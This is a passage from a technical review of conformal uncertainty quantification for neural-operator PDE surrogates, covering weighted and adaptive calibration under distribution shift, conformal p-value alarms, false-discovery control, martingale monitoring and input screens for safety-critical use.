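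On a grid the distance is below 1, but it can approach 1 quickly as the grid becomes finer. Stiller and colleagues work this out for a field that rises by the same amount everywhere, with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 at each of p grid points. They use a more general bound by Barber and colleagues, whose distance compares the data before and after the new example trades places with a calibration example. If the field has risen by Δ, that distance is

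d_TV = 2Φ(Δ√(2p) / 2) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. For a rise of 0.1, the distance is 0.06 with one grid point, 0.52 with 100 and 0.97 with 1,000. A target of 90% then guarantees about 84%, 38% and nothing. Real fields are smoother than independent noise, so the distance may grow more slowly. Stiller and colleagues recommend calibrating only on a coarser grid or on the region that matters, such as the depths of a lake where certain fish live.

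When the distance is 1, the bound is useless, but coverage may still be good. Stiller and colleagues tested unstable equations because ordinary diffusion smooths the field over time, which makes coverage at later times trivially easy. Coverage depends only on the nonconformity scores, so the bound also holds with the distance between the two score distributions, which can be much smaller. But estimating that distance requires solved examples from the new distribution, and a user with enough of those could recalibrate instead.

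### Giving some calibration examples more weight

Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives more influence to calibration examples that resemble the inputs now in use. The weight of an input a is the density ratio

w(a) = p_test(a) / p_cal(a)

An input three times as common in use as in calibration gets a weight of 3. The method divides each weight by the total of all the weights, including the new input's, to get each input's share. The threshold is the smallest calibration score for which the shares of all calibration scores at or below it add up to at least 1 − α. If all the calibration shares together add up to less than 1 − α, the band is infinite.

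The nine calibration errors from the earlier pressure example, 0.3 to 2.5 kilopascals, gave an interval of ±1.8 at α = 0.2. Suppose the three examples with the largest errors (1.4, 1.8 and 2.5) come from a kind of rock that is now three times as common, and the new input is of that kind. The total weight is 6 × 1 + 3 × 3 + 3 = 18. Errors up to 1.8 make up only 12/18, or 67%, of that weight, which is below the required 80%. Including the 2.5 error raises the share to 83%, so the interval widens to ±2.5. If the new input had a weight of 4, all nine errors together would make up only 79%, and the interval would be infinite.

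With the correct weights, coverage is again at least 1 − α on average. *KMM-CP* (2026) restates the theorem with two conditions. First, the relation between input and output must stay the same, which a deterministic solver ensures if the network receives all the solver's inputs. Second, every kind of input that can occur in use must also be able to occur in calibration. Outside the calibration range, p_cal is zero, so there are no calibration samples to reweight.

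Jha's shifted diffusivity fields come close to that case. They exceed 1 everywhere, whereas a typical training field is below 1 over roughly half the plate. A calibration set of a few hundred ordinary fields would probably contain none like them.

The most detailed test of weighting under graded shifts does not involve neural operators. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, used seven engineering datasets on subjects such as the strength of concrete and the resistance of yacht hulls. Under the mild shift, the test inputs leaned towards one end of the training range. Under the severe shift, they lay beyond it or came from a new regime, such as an engine fault absent from training. The average coverage, with a target of 95%, was:

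| Method | No shift | Mild shift | Mild shift, worst subgroup | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-width band | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% |
| Calibrated quantiles | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% |
| Calibrated Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% |
| Weighted calibrated quantiles, finite intervals only | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% |

Weighting worked well under the mild shift. Under the severe shift, the 88% applies only to the few inputs that received a finite interval. On the five datasets with test inputs beyond the training range, the method returned an infinite interval for 98% of those inputs. Lawal and colleagues consider this the right response, since the calibration data contain no information about that region. The finite intervals were not always reliable. On the concrete dataset, 3% of the inputs received one, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true strength. Among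 the methods that always gave a finite interval, the Gaussian process had the highest coverage, but its intervals averaged two-thirds of the target's full range.

Infinite intervals also appeared under the mild shift when a few calibration examples held most of the weight. The effective sample size measures this:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

In the rock example, the effective sample size is 15²/33, or 6.8 instead of 9. On the yacht data, it averaged 7, and 76% of the inputs received an infinite interval. On the four datasets where it was above 120, at most 1% did. Replacing the estimated weights with exact ones made infinite intervals slightly more common (28% instead of 26%), so the cause was a shortage of relevant examples rather than inaccurate weights.

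For whole fields, estimating the weights is also a serious problem. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) names the difficulty of evaluating density ratios in high-dimensional spaces as a main obstacle to using such methods in practice. Stiller and colleagues found a case where the ratio has an exact formula. If the equation is linear and the initial state is Gaussian, the state stays Gaussian, and its mean and covariance can be computed from the equation.

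Even exact weights become extreme on fine grids. In the example of the rising field, a typical new field has 2.7 times the weight of a typical calibration field when the grid has 100 points, and about 22,000 times the weight when it has 1,000. With 99 calibration fields and α = 0.1, a weight ratio of 11 is enough to make the band infinite.

Stiller and colleagues calculated weights from estimated means and covariances. They tested this method on unstable linear equations and on three sets of measurements, including lake temperatures. It was the only method that consistently reached the 90% coverage target, partly by returning infinite bands. Its guarantee does not extend to nonlinear equations. The usual way to estimate weights, training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, often gave coverage below the target.

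### Adjusting the band as true values arrive

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, needs no knowledge of how the inputs have changed. After each prediction, the user checks whether the band contained the truth and adjusts the failure probability for the next one:

α_next = α_now + η (α − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the band missed and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.01, a miss lowers the working value from 0.100 to 0.091, which widens the next band. A success raises the working value by 0.001.

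In the version of the result in *SPLICE* (2026), the share of misses over T predictions then differs from α by at most about 1/(ηT), whatever the data. With η = 0.01, this allows a difference of ten percentage points after 1,000 predictions and one point after 10,000. With a larger η, the band reacts faster but its width fluctuates more.

The guarantee can hold even when the bands are useless. Suppose the user keeps the same 99 calibration scores and a lasting shift makes every new score larger than all of them. After eleven misses in a row, the working value is 0.001 and the band is infinite. Nine infinite bands then raise it to 0.010, where the method returns a finite band that misses, and the cycle repeats. Coverage over each cycle is exactly 90%, but no finite band contains the truth.

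The guarantee is also an average over time, so the band could meet it and still fail in every storm. Stiller and colleagues object that in many PDE problems a single miss can be fatal. They tested a version that chooses η automatically, but it did not consistently reach the target coverage within the 20 or so time steps available.

Above all, the method needs true outcomes. A weather forecaster gets them from the next day's measurements, but an engineer who uses a surrogate to avoid running the solver has none. The engineer could get some by running the solver on a random sample of the inputs, but T would then count only the sampled inputs.

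### Forecasts built on forecasts

Many neural operators forecast one step at a time and use each prediction as the input for the next. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (2026) notes that only the first prediction starts entirely from correct data, and that the model's own errors increasingly shape the later inputs. A band calibrated on single steps from correct inputs therefore loses its guarantee from the second step on.

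*Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026) analyses how these errors accumulate. Let ε be the largest error the network makes in one step from a correct input, and L the largest factor by which a step can stretch the difference between two inputs. The error E_n after n steps then satisfies

E_(n+1) ≤ L E_n + ε

With ε = 0.01 and L = 1, the error after ten steps is at most 0.10. With L = 1.1, the bound is 0.16 after ten steps and 11.6 after 50. A network can't imitate a chaotic flow unless L is above 1, so better training can slow this growth but not prevent it.

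When forecasts have a fixed length, the user can calibrate on whole forecasts. They run the network from each calibration field's initial state for as many steps as it will run in use, then rank the errors at each step separately. The tenth step, for example, gets its own multiplier from the errors of ten-step forecasts. The guarantee holds however fast the errors grow, as long as new forecasts start from the same distribution of initial states. It does not extend past the last calibrated step.

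All snapshots from one simulation must go into the same set, whether training, calibration or test. Lawal and colleagues measured the effect of breaking this rule, using aircraft engine data with many readings per engine. Their model was a set of decision trees. When they calibrated on engines the model had not trained on, a constant-width band covered 96% of the readings from new engines. When they divided the readings at random, so that each engine contributed to both training and calibration, coverage fell to 90%. In the worst subgroup, it fell from 90% to 78%. The random split made the calibration errors too small because the model had already trained on other readings from the same engines.

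Few studies have tested weighted or adaptive methods on neural operators, and hardly any have tested them on forecasts with accumulating errors. Stiller and colleagues come closest. They follow systems over many time steps but start every prediction from the true state, so the surrogate's errors never feed back into its inputs. They also tried Harris and Liu's method for operator models, which assumes that errors at nearby times are nearly exchangeable. It did not consistently reach the target coverage either, and Stiller and colleagues see no practical way to check its assumption.

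### Recalibrating after an update

Updating the network on new data reduces the error itself. Deng and colleagues' surrogate is quick to update because its internal weights are random and fixed, so training only fits the final linear layer. Updating it on 200 solved examples from later in the flow took 0.6 seconds and cut the error at the last snapshot from 29% to 7.9%.

The old error bands do not carry over to the updated network, because their multiplier reflects the errors of the old weights on the earlier stretch of the flow. Deng and colleagues calibrated the bands on 300 fields with the network frozen, and pooled coverage was close to the 95% target on all four test problems. They report no recalibration or coverage after the update. The 200 new examples can't replace the old calibration set, because the network has been fitted to them.

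The user could instead leave 99 of the 200 out of the update and calibrate on those, but this would make the update less accurate. Each later update needs a new calibration set, because the network has changed again and the inputs may have too.

Another option is to record the error on each new example just before using it for an update. This needs no extra solver runs, but most of the recorded errors come from earlier versions of the network, so the ranking proof does not apply. If the network keeps improving, the band will tend to be too wide. Because true outcomes arrive in this setting, adaptive conformal inference can correct the width over time, and it guarantees coverage on average over the long run.

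## How can a calibration set be used to raise an alarm on an anomalous input?

An error band looks the same whether or not its guarantee still holds, so the user needs a separate alarm that checks each new input. The alarm uses an alarm score, which the user can compute without the true solution and which should be larger when the prediction is worse. The calibration set shows how large this score gets on ordinary inputs, and therefore how large it must be to suggest that an input is anomalous.

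### Ranking the new input

With n calibration inputs, the conformal p-value of a new input is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new one) / (n + 1)

Suppose there are 199 calibration inputs, and exactly one of them has a score at least as large as the new input's. Then p = 2/200 = 0.01. By the same ranking argument as for error bands, the score of an exchangeable input lands in the top two of the 200 with a probability of 2/200. If an alarm flags every input with p ≤ t, its false-alarm rate is therefore at most t:

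P(p ≤ t) ≤ t for an ordinary input

With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 requires at least 999 of them. With only 199, an alarm that triggers at p ≤ 0.001 would never go off, even for an input of pure noise.

Collecting 999 calibration inputs is easier for an alarm than for an error band. The alarm's score doesn't involve the true solution, so, as with calibration on residuals, nobody has to compute solutions for these inputs. The network must not have trained on them, though, because ensemble disagreement and residuals tend to be smaller on training inputs.

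The guarantee limits only the rate of false alarms. Random scores would satisfy it too, but they would flag anomalous inputs no more often than ordinary ones. A p-value of 0.01 means that about one ordinary input in 100 would score at least this high. It doesn't measure the error on this input or the probability that the prediction is good.

Like coverage, the false-alarm rate is an average over calibration sets. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) apply the Beta law to the false-alarm rate of a single calibrated alarm in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. With 199 calibration inputs and t = 0.01, the true rate has a 9% chance of exceeding 2%. With 999 inputs and t = 0.001, it has a 5% chance of exceeding 0.3%, three times the intended rate. A user who flags only scores above every calibration score needs 2,302 calibration inputs to be 90% confident that the false-alarm rate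 is at most 1 in 1,000.

Bates and colleagues also construct adjusted p-values that are valid at every threshold at once, with a confidence level the user chooses. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, the adjustment raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. Lowering it to 0.001 again takes about 4,600 calibration inputs.

### Calibration does not improve the ranking

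A calibrated error band is no better at detecting anomalous inputs than the raw uncertainty estimate, because calibration multiplies every band by the same constant. If three inputs have average widths of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, a multiplier of 1.6 turns these into 0.016, 0.032 and 0.08, and their order is unchanged. The p-value and the AUROC depend only on this order, so they don't change either. Calibration can still give an alarm a known false-alarm rate.

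Tan, Rangwala and Maddix (2026) note in *Threshold-Aware Conformal Routing* that multiplying the raw estimate by a constant leaves the final band unchanged, because the calibration multiplier is divided by the same constant.

Other changes to the score do affect the ranking. The user has to reduce the widths across a field to one number, and the ranking depends on how this is done. If the raw estimate is large only around one thin channel in the rock, the maximum width will show it but the average may not. Dividing the width by the size of the predicted field also changes the ranking, and so can using a separate multiplier at every location, as Garg and Chakraborty's method does.

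Tan and colleagues use the width differently, for decisions that depend on whether a quantity such as drag is above a fixed limit. For example, the predicted drag might be 0.30 and the limit 0.33. If the calibrated interval is ±0.02, it lies entirely below the limit and the user accepts the prediction. If the interval is ±0.05, it crosses the limit and the user runs the solver. An accepted decision can be wrong only if the interval misses the true value, so at most a fraction α of all inputs lead to an accepted wrong decision.

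To save solver runs, they trained the raw estimate to be small for inputs near the limit. On six datasets, including Darcy flow, this reduced solver runs by 14% to 75% compared with an interval of constant width. Using the spread of a deep ensemble as the raw estimate led to more solver runs than using the trained estimate. The method is a good way to decide when to run the solver on familiar inputs, but it is not an alarm for anomalous ones. Its guarantee assumes exchangeability, and a very wrong prediction far from the limit passes if its interval is narrow.

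### Six candidate scores

Since calibration can't repair a poor ranking, the choice of score determines how many bad predictions the alarm catches.

| Alarm score | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average or maximum band width | A raw uncertainty estimate | Errors that the raw estimate does not reflect |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several trained networks | Errors that all members share |
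| Distance between features | Stored features of the training inputs | Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features |
| Input likelihood | A generative model of the inputs | Familiar inputs that are hard to solve |
| PDE residual | The governing equation and the full predicted field | Large errors that barely violate the equation |
| Joint likelihood of input and prediction | A generative model of solved examples | Wrong predictions that look plausible |

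The usual distance between features is the Mahalanobis distance. For a feature vector h, with μ and C the mean and covariance of the training features, it is

d = √( (h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ) )

*Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks using Distance to Modelled Embedding* (2021) explains that Mahalanobis distance, unlike Euclidean distance, accounts for correlations between features and for differences in how much each feature varies. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a departure of 0.5 from the mean counts as 0.5 in the first and 5 in the second.

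In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) found that, in image classification, this distance was highly effective when the new images were very different in kind from the training images, but often failed when they were similar. A similar weakness would be serious for a surrogate, because Jha's networks failed on diffusivity fields whose patches had the same typical size and shape as those in training.

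An advantage of the PDE residual is that it checks the prediction itself. Mou, Ammons and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the solution operator of standing waves with a Fourier neural operator*, used it on water waves. They withheld the steepest waves from training in one experiment and the flattest in another, then compared the residual with the true errors on the withheld waves. For waves beyond the solved examples, they judged each prediction by both its residual and the responses of networks trained on different parts of the data. An alarm also needs a clear definition of error, because on the flattest waves the absolute error stayed small while the relative error grew.

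A residual is less informative if the method has already adjusted its prediction to reduce it. *Error-Conditioned Neural Solvers* (2026) examines hybrid methods that do this. In ill-conditioned problems, the adjustment often lowered the residual without making the solution accurate. Some surrogates have no usable residual at all. Huang and Stuart point out that their car network, for example, predicts only the pressure on the surface, while the full equations also involve the flow around the car.

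With more computation, the residual can become an estimate of the error. Singh, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design*, linearise the equation around the prediction û and solve

R′(û) e = −R(û)

where R(û) is the residual, R′(û) is its derivative with respect to the field, and e estimates the correction that û needs. This is one step of Newton's method, with the neural operator's prediction as the starting point. Their theorem says that the average gap between e and the true correction is at most a constant times the average squared error.

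If that constant is 1, errors of 0.1 leave a gap of at most 0.01, but errors of 2 allow a gap of up to 4. So for nonlinear equations, the theorem's bound is loosest when the prediction is worst. For Darcy flow, which is linear in the pressure, the estimate is exact on the solver's grid, but computing it takes as much work as solving the original problem. Singh and colleagues avoid this computation at prediction time by using the estimates to train a correction in advance.

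Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition*, get a formula for the error by restricting the network's design. Their network handles elliptic equations, the class that includes Darcy flow, and multiplies each component of the input by a learned factor. Suppose the permeability is fixed and the inflow f varies. If μ_k are the eigenvalues of the equation's operator, f_k the matching components of the inflow, and h(μ_k) the learned factors, the squared error in the energy norm is

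Σ μ_k (h(μ_k) − 1/μ_k)² f_k²

An input is therefore likely to cause a large error if it has large components where the network's factor is wrong. The formula is less useful as an alarm for single inputs, because anyone who knows every f_k and μ_k can divide one by the other to get the exact solution. It is more useful for predicting which kinds of input will cause large errors.

### An early test on Darcy flow

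In 2022, Psaros and colleagues compared three alarm scores for their Darcy DeepONet. They trained it on permeability fields with a correlation length of 0.25, which sets the typical size of the patches of high and low permeability. They also trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on the same fields, which turns a list of random numbers θ into a new field that resembles the training fields.

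For a new field, they searched for the θ that reproduced it best. One score was the mismatch that remained between the field and its reproduction, since a GAN may be unable to reproduce a field unlike its training data. Another was the negative log-likelihood of θ, which is high when the field requires an improbable θ. The last was the average standard deviation across five DeepONets.

When the correlation length fell to 0.15, the average error rose by about 60%. The mismatch rose by 60%, the negative log-likelihood by 37% and the ensemble's standard deviation by 57%. For correlation lengths above 0.25, which were also outside the training range, the error fell below its level within that range. All three scores followed the error's trend.

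These figures are averages over 100 fields at each correlation length, so they do not show how often an alarm could distinguish a single unfamiliar field from the familiar ones. The researchers suggest comparing a new input's score with the average over about ten familiar inputs, but that comparison has no known false-alarm rate. A p-value from the same ten inputs would have one, although it could not go below 1/11.

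### The likelihood of input and prediction together

The most detailed test of an alarm for scientific surrogates is by Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*. Their score is the joint likelihood p(a, û) of the input a and the network's own prediction û. It splits into two parts:

log p(a, û) = log p(a) + log p(û | a)

The first part is low for an unusual input. The second is low for a prediction that does not resemble the solutions of similar inputs. They estimate the sum in four steps:

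1. Stack the input and the true solution of each training example into one array.
2. Train a diffusion model on these arrays. This means adding random noise of different strengths and training a network to remove it. The trained network also reveals the direction in which the arrays become more probable.
3. For a new input, stack the input and the surrogate's prediction, and follow these directions backwards until the array has turned into noise.
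4. Take the known log-density of that noise and correct it for the stretching along the way. If the path stretches a small region to twice its size, for example, the original density was twice the final one.

Training the diffusion model does not involve the surrogate, so one diffusion model can serve several surrogates. But each surrogate needs its own threshold, because the likelihoods of different surrogates are not comparable. On the wave equation, one version of the Fourier neural operator had higher likelihoods than two other networks but also larger errors.

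The score rests on a rough argument that the error should be at most a small constant divided by the likelihood. The argument assumes a smooth density that is nowhere zero. Data from a deterministic solver break this assumption because each input has exactly one solution, so any other input-solution pair has a density of zero. In practice, the diffusion model returns finite values because it learns a blurred version of the distribution. The argument also concerns typical examples from the training distribution, so evidence about how the score performs on unfamiliar inputs has to come from experiments.

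Raonić and colleagues flag an input if its log-likelihood is more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median for 32 samples from the training distribution. If the log-likelihoods were Gaussian, this would flag about 7% of ordinary inputs, but that rate is not guaranteed. They mention conformal calibration as an alternative. With 32 samples, however, a conformal p-value cannot be smaller than 1/33, so an alarm with a guaranteed false-alarm rate below 3% could never go off. The samples also appear to come from the training set itself, in which case the conformal guarantee would not hold.

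They tested the alarm on five problems. The first surrogate predicts waves from random initial patterns, and its test patterns came from a wider range than its training patterns. The second and third predict fluid flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations. One was trained on piecewise-constant vorticity and the other on a mixture of three kinds of flow, and both were tested on six kinds of flow. The fourth was trained to forecast humidity in South America and tested there and on three other regions. The fifth marks tumours in brain scans.

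An error counts as large if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the errors on the samples used to set the threshold (the 90th for the brain scans). The two middle columns of the table below give shares of all test inputs, and the last gives the share of large-error predictions that the alarm missed.

| Problem | AUROC | Large error, no alarm | Small error, alarm | Large errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
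| Wave equation | 0.936 | 4.0% | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Navier–Stokes, piecewise-constant | 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Navier–Stokes, mixture | 0.992 | 0.9% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Humidity | 0.992 | 3.4% | 1.0% | 4.6% |
| Brain tumours | 0.808 | 7.7% | 18.0% | 25.3% |

The published table labels the figures in its "large error, no alarm" column as false positive rates, but they are rates of missed alarms. In the wave case, the alarm flagged about 15% of good predictions, not the 4.0% that the label suggests.

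The near-perfect results on the fluid problems are partly due to the test data. The six kinds of flow had very different errors, so a score that separates the kinds also separates the errors. The wave test is harder because there is no sharp boundary between familiar and unfamiliar patterns. Lowering the threshold on this test from the 5th percentile of the sample likelihoods to the 1st raised missed alarms from 6.1% to 10.6% of all inputs, or about a third of the bad predictions.

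On the wave equation, they also compared the joint likelihood with the spread from Monte Carlo dropout and from Rate-In, a version that adapts the dropout rates to each input. For this comparison they trained a new surrogate with 10% dropout:

| Alarm score | AUROC | Time per input |
|---|---|---|
| Joint likelihood | 0.955 | 0.02 s |
| Rate-In, 32 passes | 0.816 | 0.15 s |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 2 passes | 0.642 | 0.002 s |
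| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 passes | 0.526 | 0.028 s |

Dropout with 32 passes was barely better than chance. This fits its poor record under distribution shifts, although it is odd that more passes made it worse. The comparison does not include a deep ensemble, which has done much better than dropout elsewhere, or the PDE residual, so it shows only that the joint likelihood beats a weak competitor.

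A completely wrong prediction can also have a high likelihood. In the brain scans, most pixels show no tumour. When the researchers trained the diffusion model on the unaltered scans, predictions that missed a tumour entirely often had the highest likelihoods, because an empty mask resembles most of the training data. They fixed this by replacing the background with noise during training. A surrogate for a field that is nearly constant except in one small region might have the same problem.

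Raonić and colleagues use about 64 solved examples from the test distribution to fit a curve that converts the likelihood into an estimated error. For one unfamiliar wave pattern, the estimate was 0.21 ± 0.02 and the true error was 0.227. For one difficult flow, the estimate was 0.578 ± 0.022 and the true error was 0.451. Some misses are expected, because the stated range covers only about three-quarters of the deviations in the examples used for the fit, but this estimate was off by nearly six times the stated margin.

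### Unusual inputs and bad predictions

In the Navier–Stokes mixture, the surrogate made a bad prediction on a familiar kind of input and a good one on an unfamiliar kind. It was trained on flows built from sine waves, Gaussian vortices and shear layers (where fluid slides past fluid moving the other way). Its error on a randomly chosen sine flow was 0.451, because sine flows are so complicated that the surrogate would need many more examples to learn them. Its error on a flow built from Brownian noise, a kind it had never seen, was 0.012, which was lower than its error on the published vortex and shear-layer examples.

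An alarm based on the input alone gets both cases wrong. When Raonić and colleagues used only p(a), the sine flows had the highest likelihoods. The alarm's accuracy fell from 95% to 40%, and it missed 52% of the large errors. Including the prediction mattered more than the choice of formula. Four other scores missed 98% to 99% of the large errors when computed from a diffusion model of the inputs, and about 6% when they also included the prediction.

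Psaros and colleagues' scores based only on the permeability did follow the error, but in their test the harder fields were also the less probable ones, which was not the case for the sine flows.

The calibration set determines which inputs count as ordinary, so a poorly chosen set can make an alarm miss anomalies even when its score is good. Raonić and colleagues set their threshold for the mixture using only vortices and shear layers, leaving out the sine flows. If a user instead calibrated a conformal alarm on equal numbers of all three, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would flag on average at most 5% of inputs from the mixture. Even if every flagged input were a sine flow, the alarm would catch only 15% of the sine flows and miss the other 85%, despite their large errors.

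A user who has solutions for the calibration examples can avoid this by choosing an error tolerance and ranking new inputs only against examples that the network predicts within that tolerance. The false-alarm guarantee then applies to inputs that the network predicts well, and bad predictions on familiar inputs no longer raise the threshold.

The same ranking argument can also limit missed alarms for familiar kinds of failure. The user collects failures, meaning solved examples whose error exceeds the tolerance, and sets the threshold so that the alarm would miss at most 10% of new failures like them. This requires at least nine failures. If the network fails on 1% of ordinary inputs, finding nine takes about 900 solver runs. The guarantee does not cover kinds of failure absent from the calibration set.

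Two alarms can also run side by side, for example one on the input and one on the residual. If each has a false-alarm rate of at most 0.5%, together they flag at most 1% of ordinary inputs.

### Screening many inputs at once

An engineer who screens 10,000 designs with a false-alarm rate of 1% can expect about 100 false alarms. If 50 of the designs are anomalous and the alarm flags all of them, about two-thirds of the flagged designs are normal. It is then more useful to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs.

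The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of the m new inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Here q is the false discovery rate that the user allows. For example, if five inputs have p-values of 0.005, 0.01, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6, and q = 0.1, the limits kq/m are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, so the procedure flags the first three inputs.

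Conformal p-values are not independent of one another because, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* explains, they all depend on the same calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new input looks more suspicious. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still keeps the false discovery rate below q, on average over calibration sets. The proof requires the ordinary inputs to be independent of one another and of the calibration set.

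Other standard tests fail, including Fisher's test, which combines all the p-values to check whether a batch contains any anomalies. If the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, a Fisher's test with a nominal error rate of 5% raises a false alarm for about 20% of clean batches. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is above 70%. Bates and colleagues provide a corrected version of the test.

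Screening also requires more calibration inputs. With 999 of them, no p-value can be below 0.001. For 10,000 designs and q = 0.1, the limit kq/m reaches 0.001 only when k = 100. If only 50 designs stand out, the procedure may flag none of them, however extreme they are. The user needs 99,999 calibration inputs to flag a single anomalous design among 10,000. A fast surrogate can produce that many scores if the score takes no solver runs, but each score takes longer to compute with an ensemble or a diffusion model.

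The false discovery rate is the average share of false alarms over many screenings, so a single list may contain a larger share. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper bounds on the share in a single list, and these bounds hold for all cut-offs at once. An engineer could then look at the results before deciding how many designs to check.

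### Monitoring a stream

Inputs often arrive one after another, and the question is whether they have begun to differ from the calibration set. Conformal martingales answer it by betting against the p-values, as *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes. For ordinary inputs, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The user starts with one unit of imaginary money and multiplies it after each input by a factor such as

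1 / (2√p)

The factor is 5 for p = 0.01, 1 for p = 0.25 and 0.5 for p = 1. Its average over evenly spread p-values is exactly 1, so the money isn't expected to grow while the inputs are ordinary. As long as they stay ordinary, the probability that the money ever reaches 100 units is at most 1%, however long the stream. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) gives the rule of raising an alarm at 100 units to keep the chance of ever raising a false one within that limit.

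Three inputs in a row with p = 0.01 multiply the money by 125 and set off the alarm. Six in a row with p = 0.05 do the same. A single input with p = 0.001 multiplies the money by only 16. A martingale therefore works well for detecting lasting changes, but the user still needs an ordinary alarm for isolated anomalies.

The simple bet becomes slower to raise an alarm over time, because it usually loses money on ordinary inputs. After 100 ordinary inputs, the typical balance is a few billionths of a unit, and it then takes about 30 inputs with p = 0.05, instead of six, to reach 100. Restarting the bet solves this, but the user then limits how often false alarms occur instead of the chance that one ever occurs.

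The 1% bound requires independent p-values. The exact method ensures this by comparing each input with all earlier ones and breaking ties at random. If the user keeps a fixed calibration set instead, the p-values for any particular set are distributed slightly unevenly, and the bet can gain from this over a long stream even though nothing has changed.

Martingales can also miss harmful shifts. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) tested them on a classifier. When the shift was present from the start, the martingales did not grow, because all the inputs they compared were already shifted. When the shift began a little later, only a small fraction of the martingales detected it, even though it cut accuracy by more than ten percentage points. The paper also shows that martingales do not generally distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones.

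*Conformal Blindness* (2026) proves that detection can fail completely by constructing a drastic change that leaves the p-values evenly spread, so no test that bets on them can detect it. The construction works even for a score based on full knowledge of the original distribution. A surrogate would have a similar problem if its errors grew after a change but its alarm scores kept the same distribution.

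Conformal martingales are already used to monitor other machine-learning models. *WATCH* (2025) extends them with weighted p-values so the monitor can adapt to some changes in the inputs. But neither martingales nor Benjamini–Hochberg screening with conformal p-values seems to have been tried on neural operators. The closest precedent is the joint residual test of Gopakumar and colleagues, which ranks each new prediction against calibration predictions but does not correct for repeated testing.

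A martingale could raise an alarm on ordinary inputs when a neural operator forecasts weather or simulates a flow, because successive states resemble each other and so are not exchangeable even when nothing unusual is happening. Independent inputs, such as new rock samples in random order, would suit it better. An optimiser's inputs drift by design, so an alarm would confirm the drift without showing whether the predictions had become worse.

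## How would these checks work in a safety-critical system?

A safety-critical system has to use error bands and alarms to decide whether to accept each prediction, run the full solver, or call a person. NVIDIA's documentation for PhysicsNeMo divides the problem into four scopes, which also suggest an order for the checks. This is the software maker's own account, and several of the tools are experimental.

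| Scope | Question | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Can the model handle this input at all? | Input screen |
| Whole prediction | Should the user trust this prediction? | Uncertainty pooled over the field |
| Local prediction | Which regions should the user distrust? | Uncertainty at each point |
| Derived quantity | How wide is the interval on the number that the user reports? | Interval on drag, peak temperature or dose |

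### One query, from input to decision

Suppose an engineer wants the drag of a new car body from a surrogate that predicts both the pressure on the car and the flow around it. The first check, the input screen in NVIDIA's *Guardrails*, uses only the shape. It reduces the surface mesh to 22 numbers, including the car's position, its extent along each axis and its surface area. It then ranks how improbable these numbers are compared with those of the training shapes. In the published example, the screen accepts shapes below the 99th percentile, warns about those from the 99th to the 99.9th, and rejects those above that.

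The 22 numbers are designed to depend on position, orientation and size, so the screen can catch a car drawn in the wrong units. A person has to fix such a mistake, because the solver would accurately compute the drag of the wrong-sized car.

The percentiles don't guarantee false-alarm rates, because the cut-offs come from the same shapes the screen was fitted to. Even with held-out shapes, a small sample would distort the rates. With cut-offs from 500 shapes, a new shape exceeds the 99.9th percentile only if it is more improbable than all 500. An ordinary new shape has a 1 in 501 chance of doing so, about twice the 1 in 1,000 that the percentile implies. Ranking new shapes against at least 999 held-out shapes would fix both problems.

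The second check runs inside the network. NVIDIA's GeoTransolver, a transformer-based surrogate, can record the lowest and highest value of each global parameter, such as inlet air speed, during training and warn when a new value falls outside that range. It also measures the average distance from a new shape's internal features to their ten nearest neighbours among stored training features. By default, it warns if this distance exceeds 1.5 times the 99th percentile for the training shapes. The warnings don't stop the run, so whoever builds the system has to add code that acts on them.

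A range check can miss an unfamiliar combination of familiar values. If the training set has low air speeds at every air density but high speeds only at low density, a high speed at high density still passes. In *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2022) asks whether such a combination should count as out-of-distribution if the model performs well on it. As a practical test, the thesis proposes withholding random combinations from training and measuring the model's performance on them.

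After the surrogate makes a prediction, the system can compare the prediction's pooled uncertainty and PDE residual with thresholds from the calibration set. A low residual does not prove that the prediction is right, and NVIDIA warns that residuals are a weaker signal when the solver's training fields have residuals well above zero.

Pooled uncertainty is useful only if it grows as fast as the error. NVIDIA recommends measuring this on unfamiliar cases with known solutions, by dividing the growth in uncertainty by the growth in error. If the error grows tenfold and the uncertainty threefold, the ratio is 0.3. Calibrating on familiar cases cannot change this ratio.

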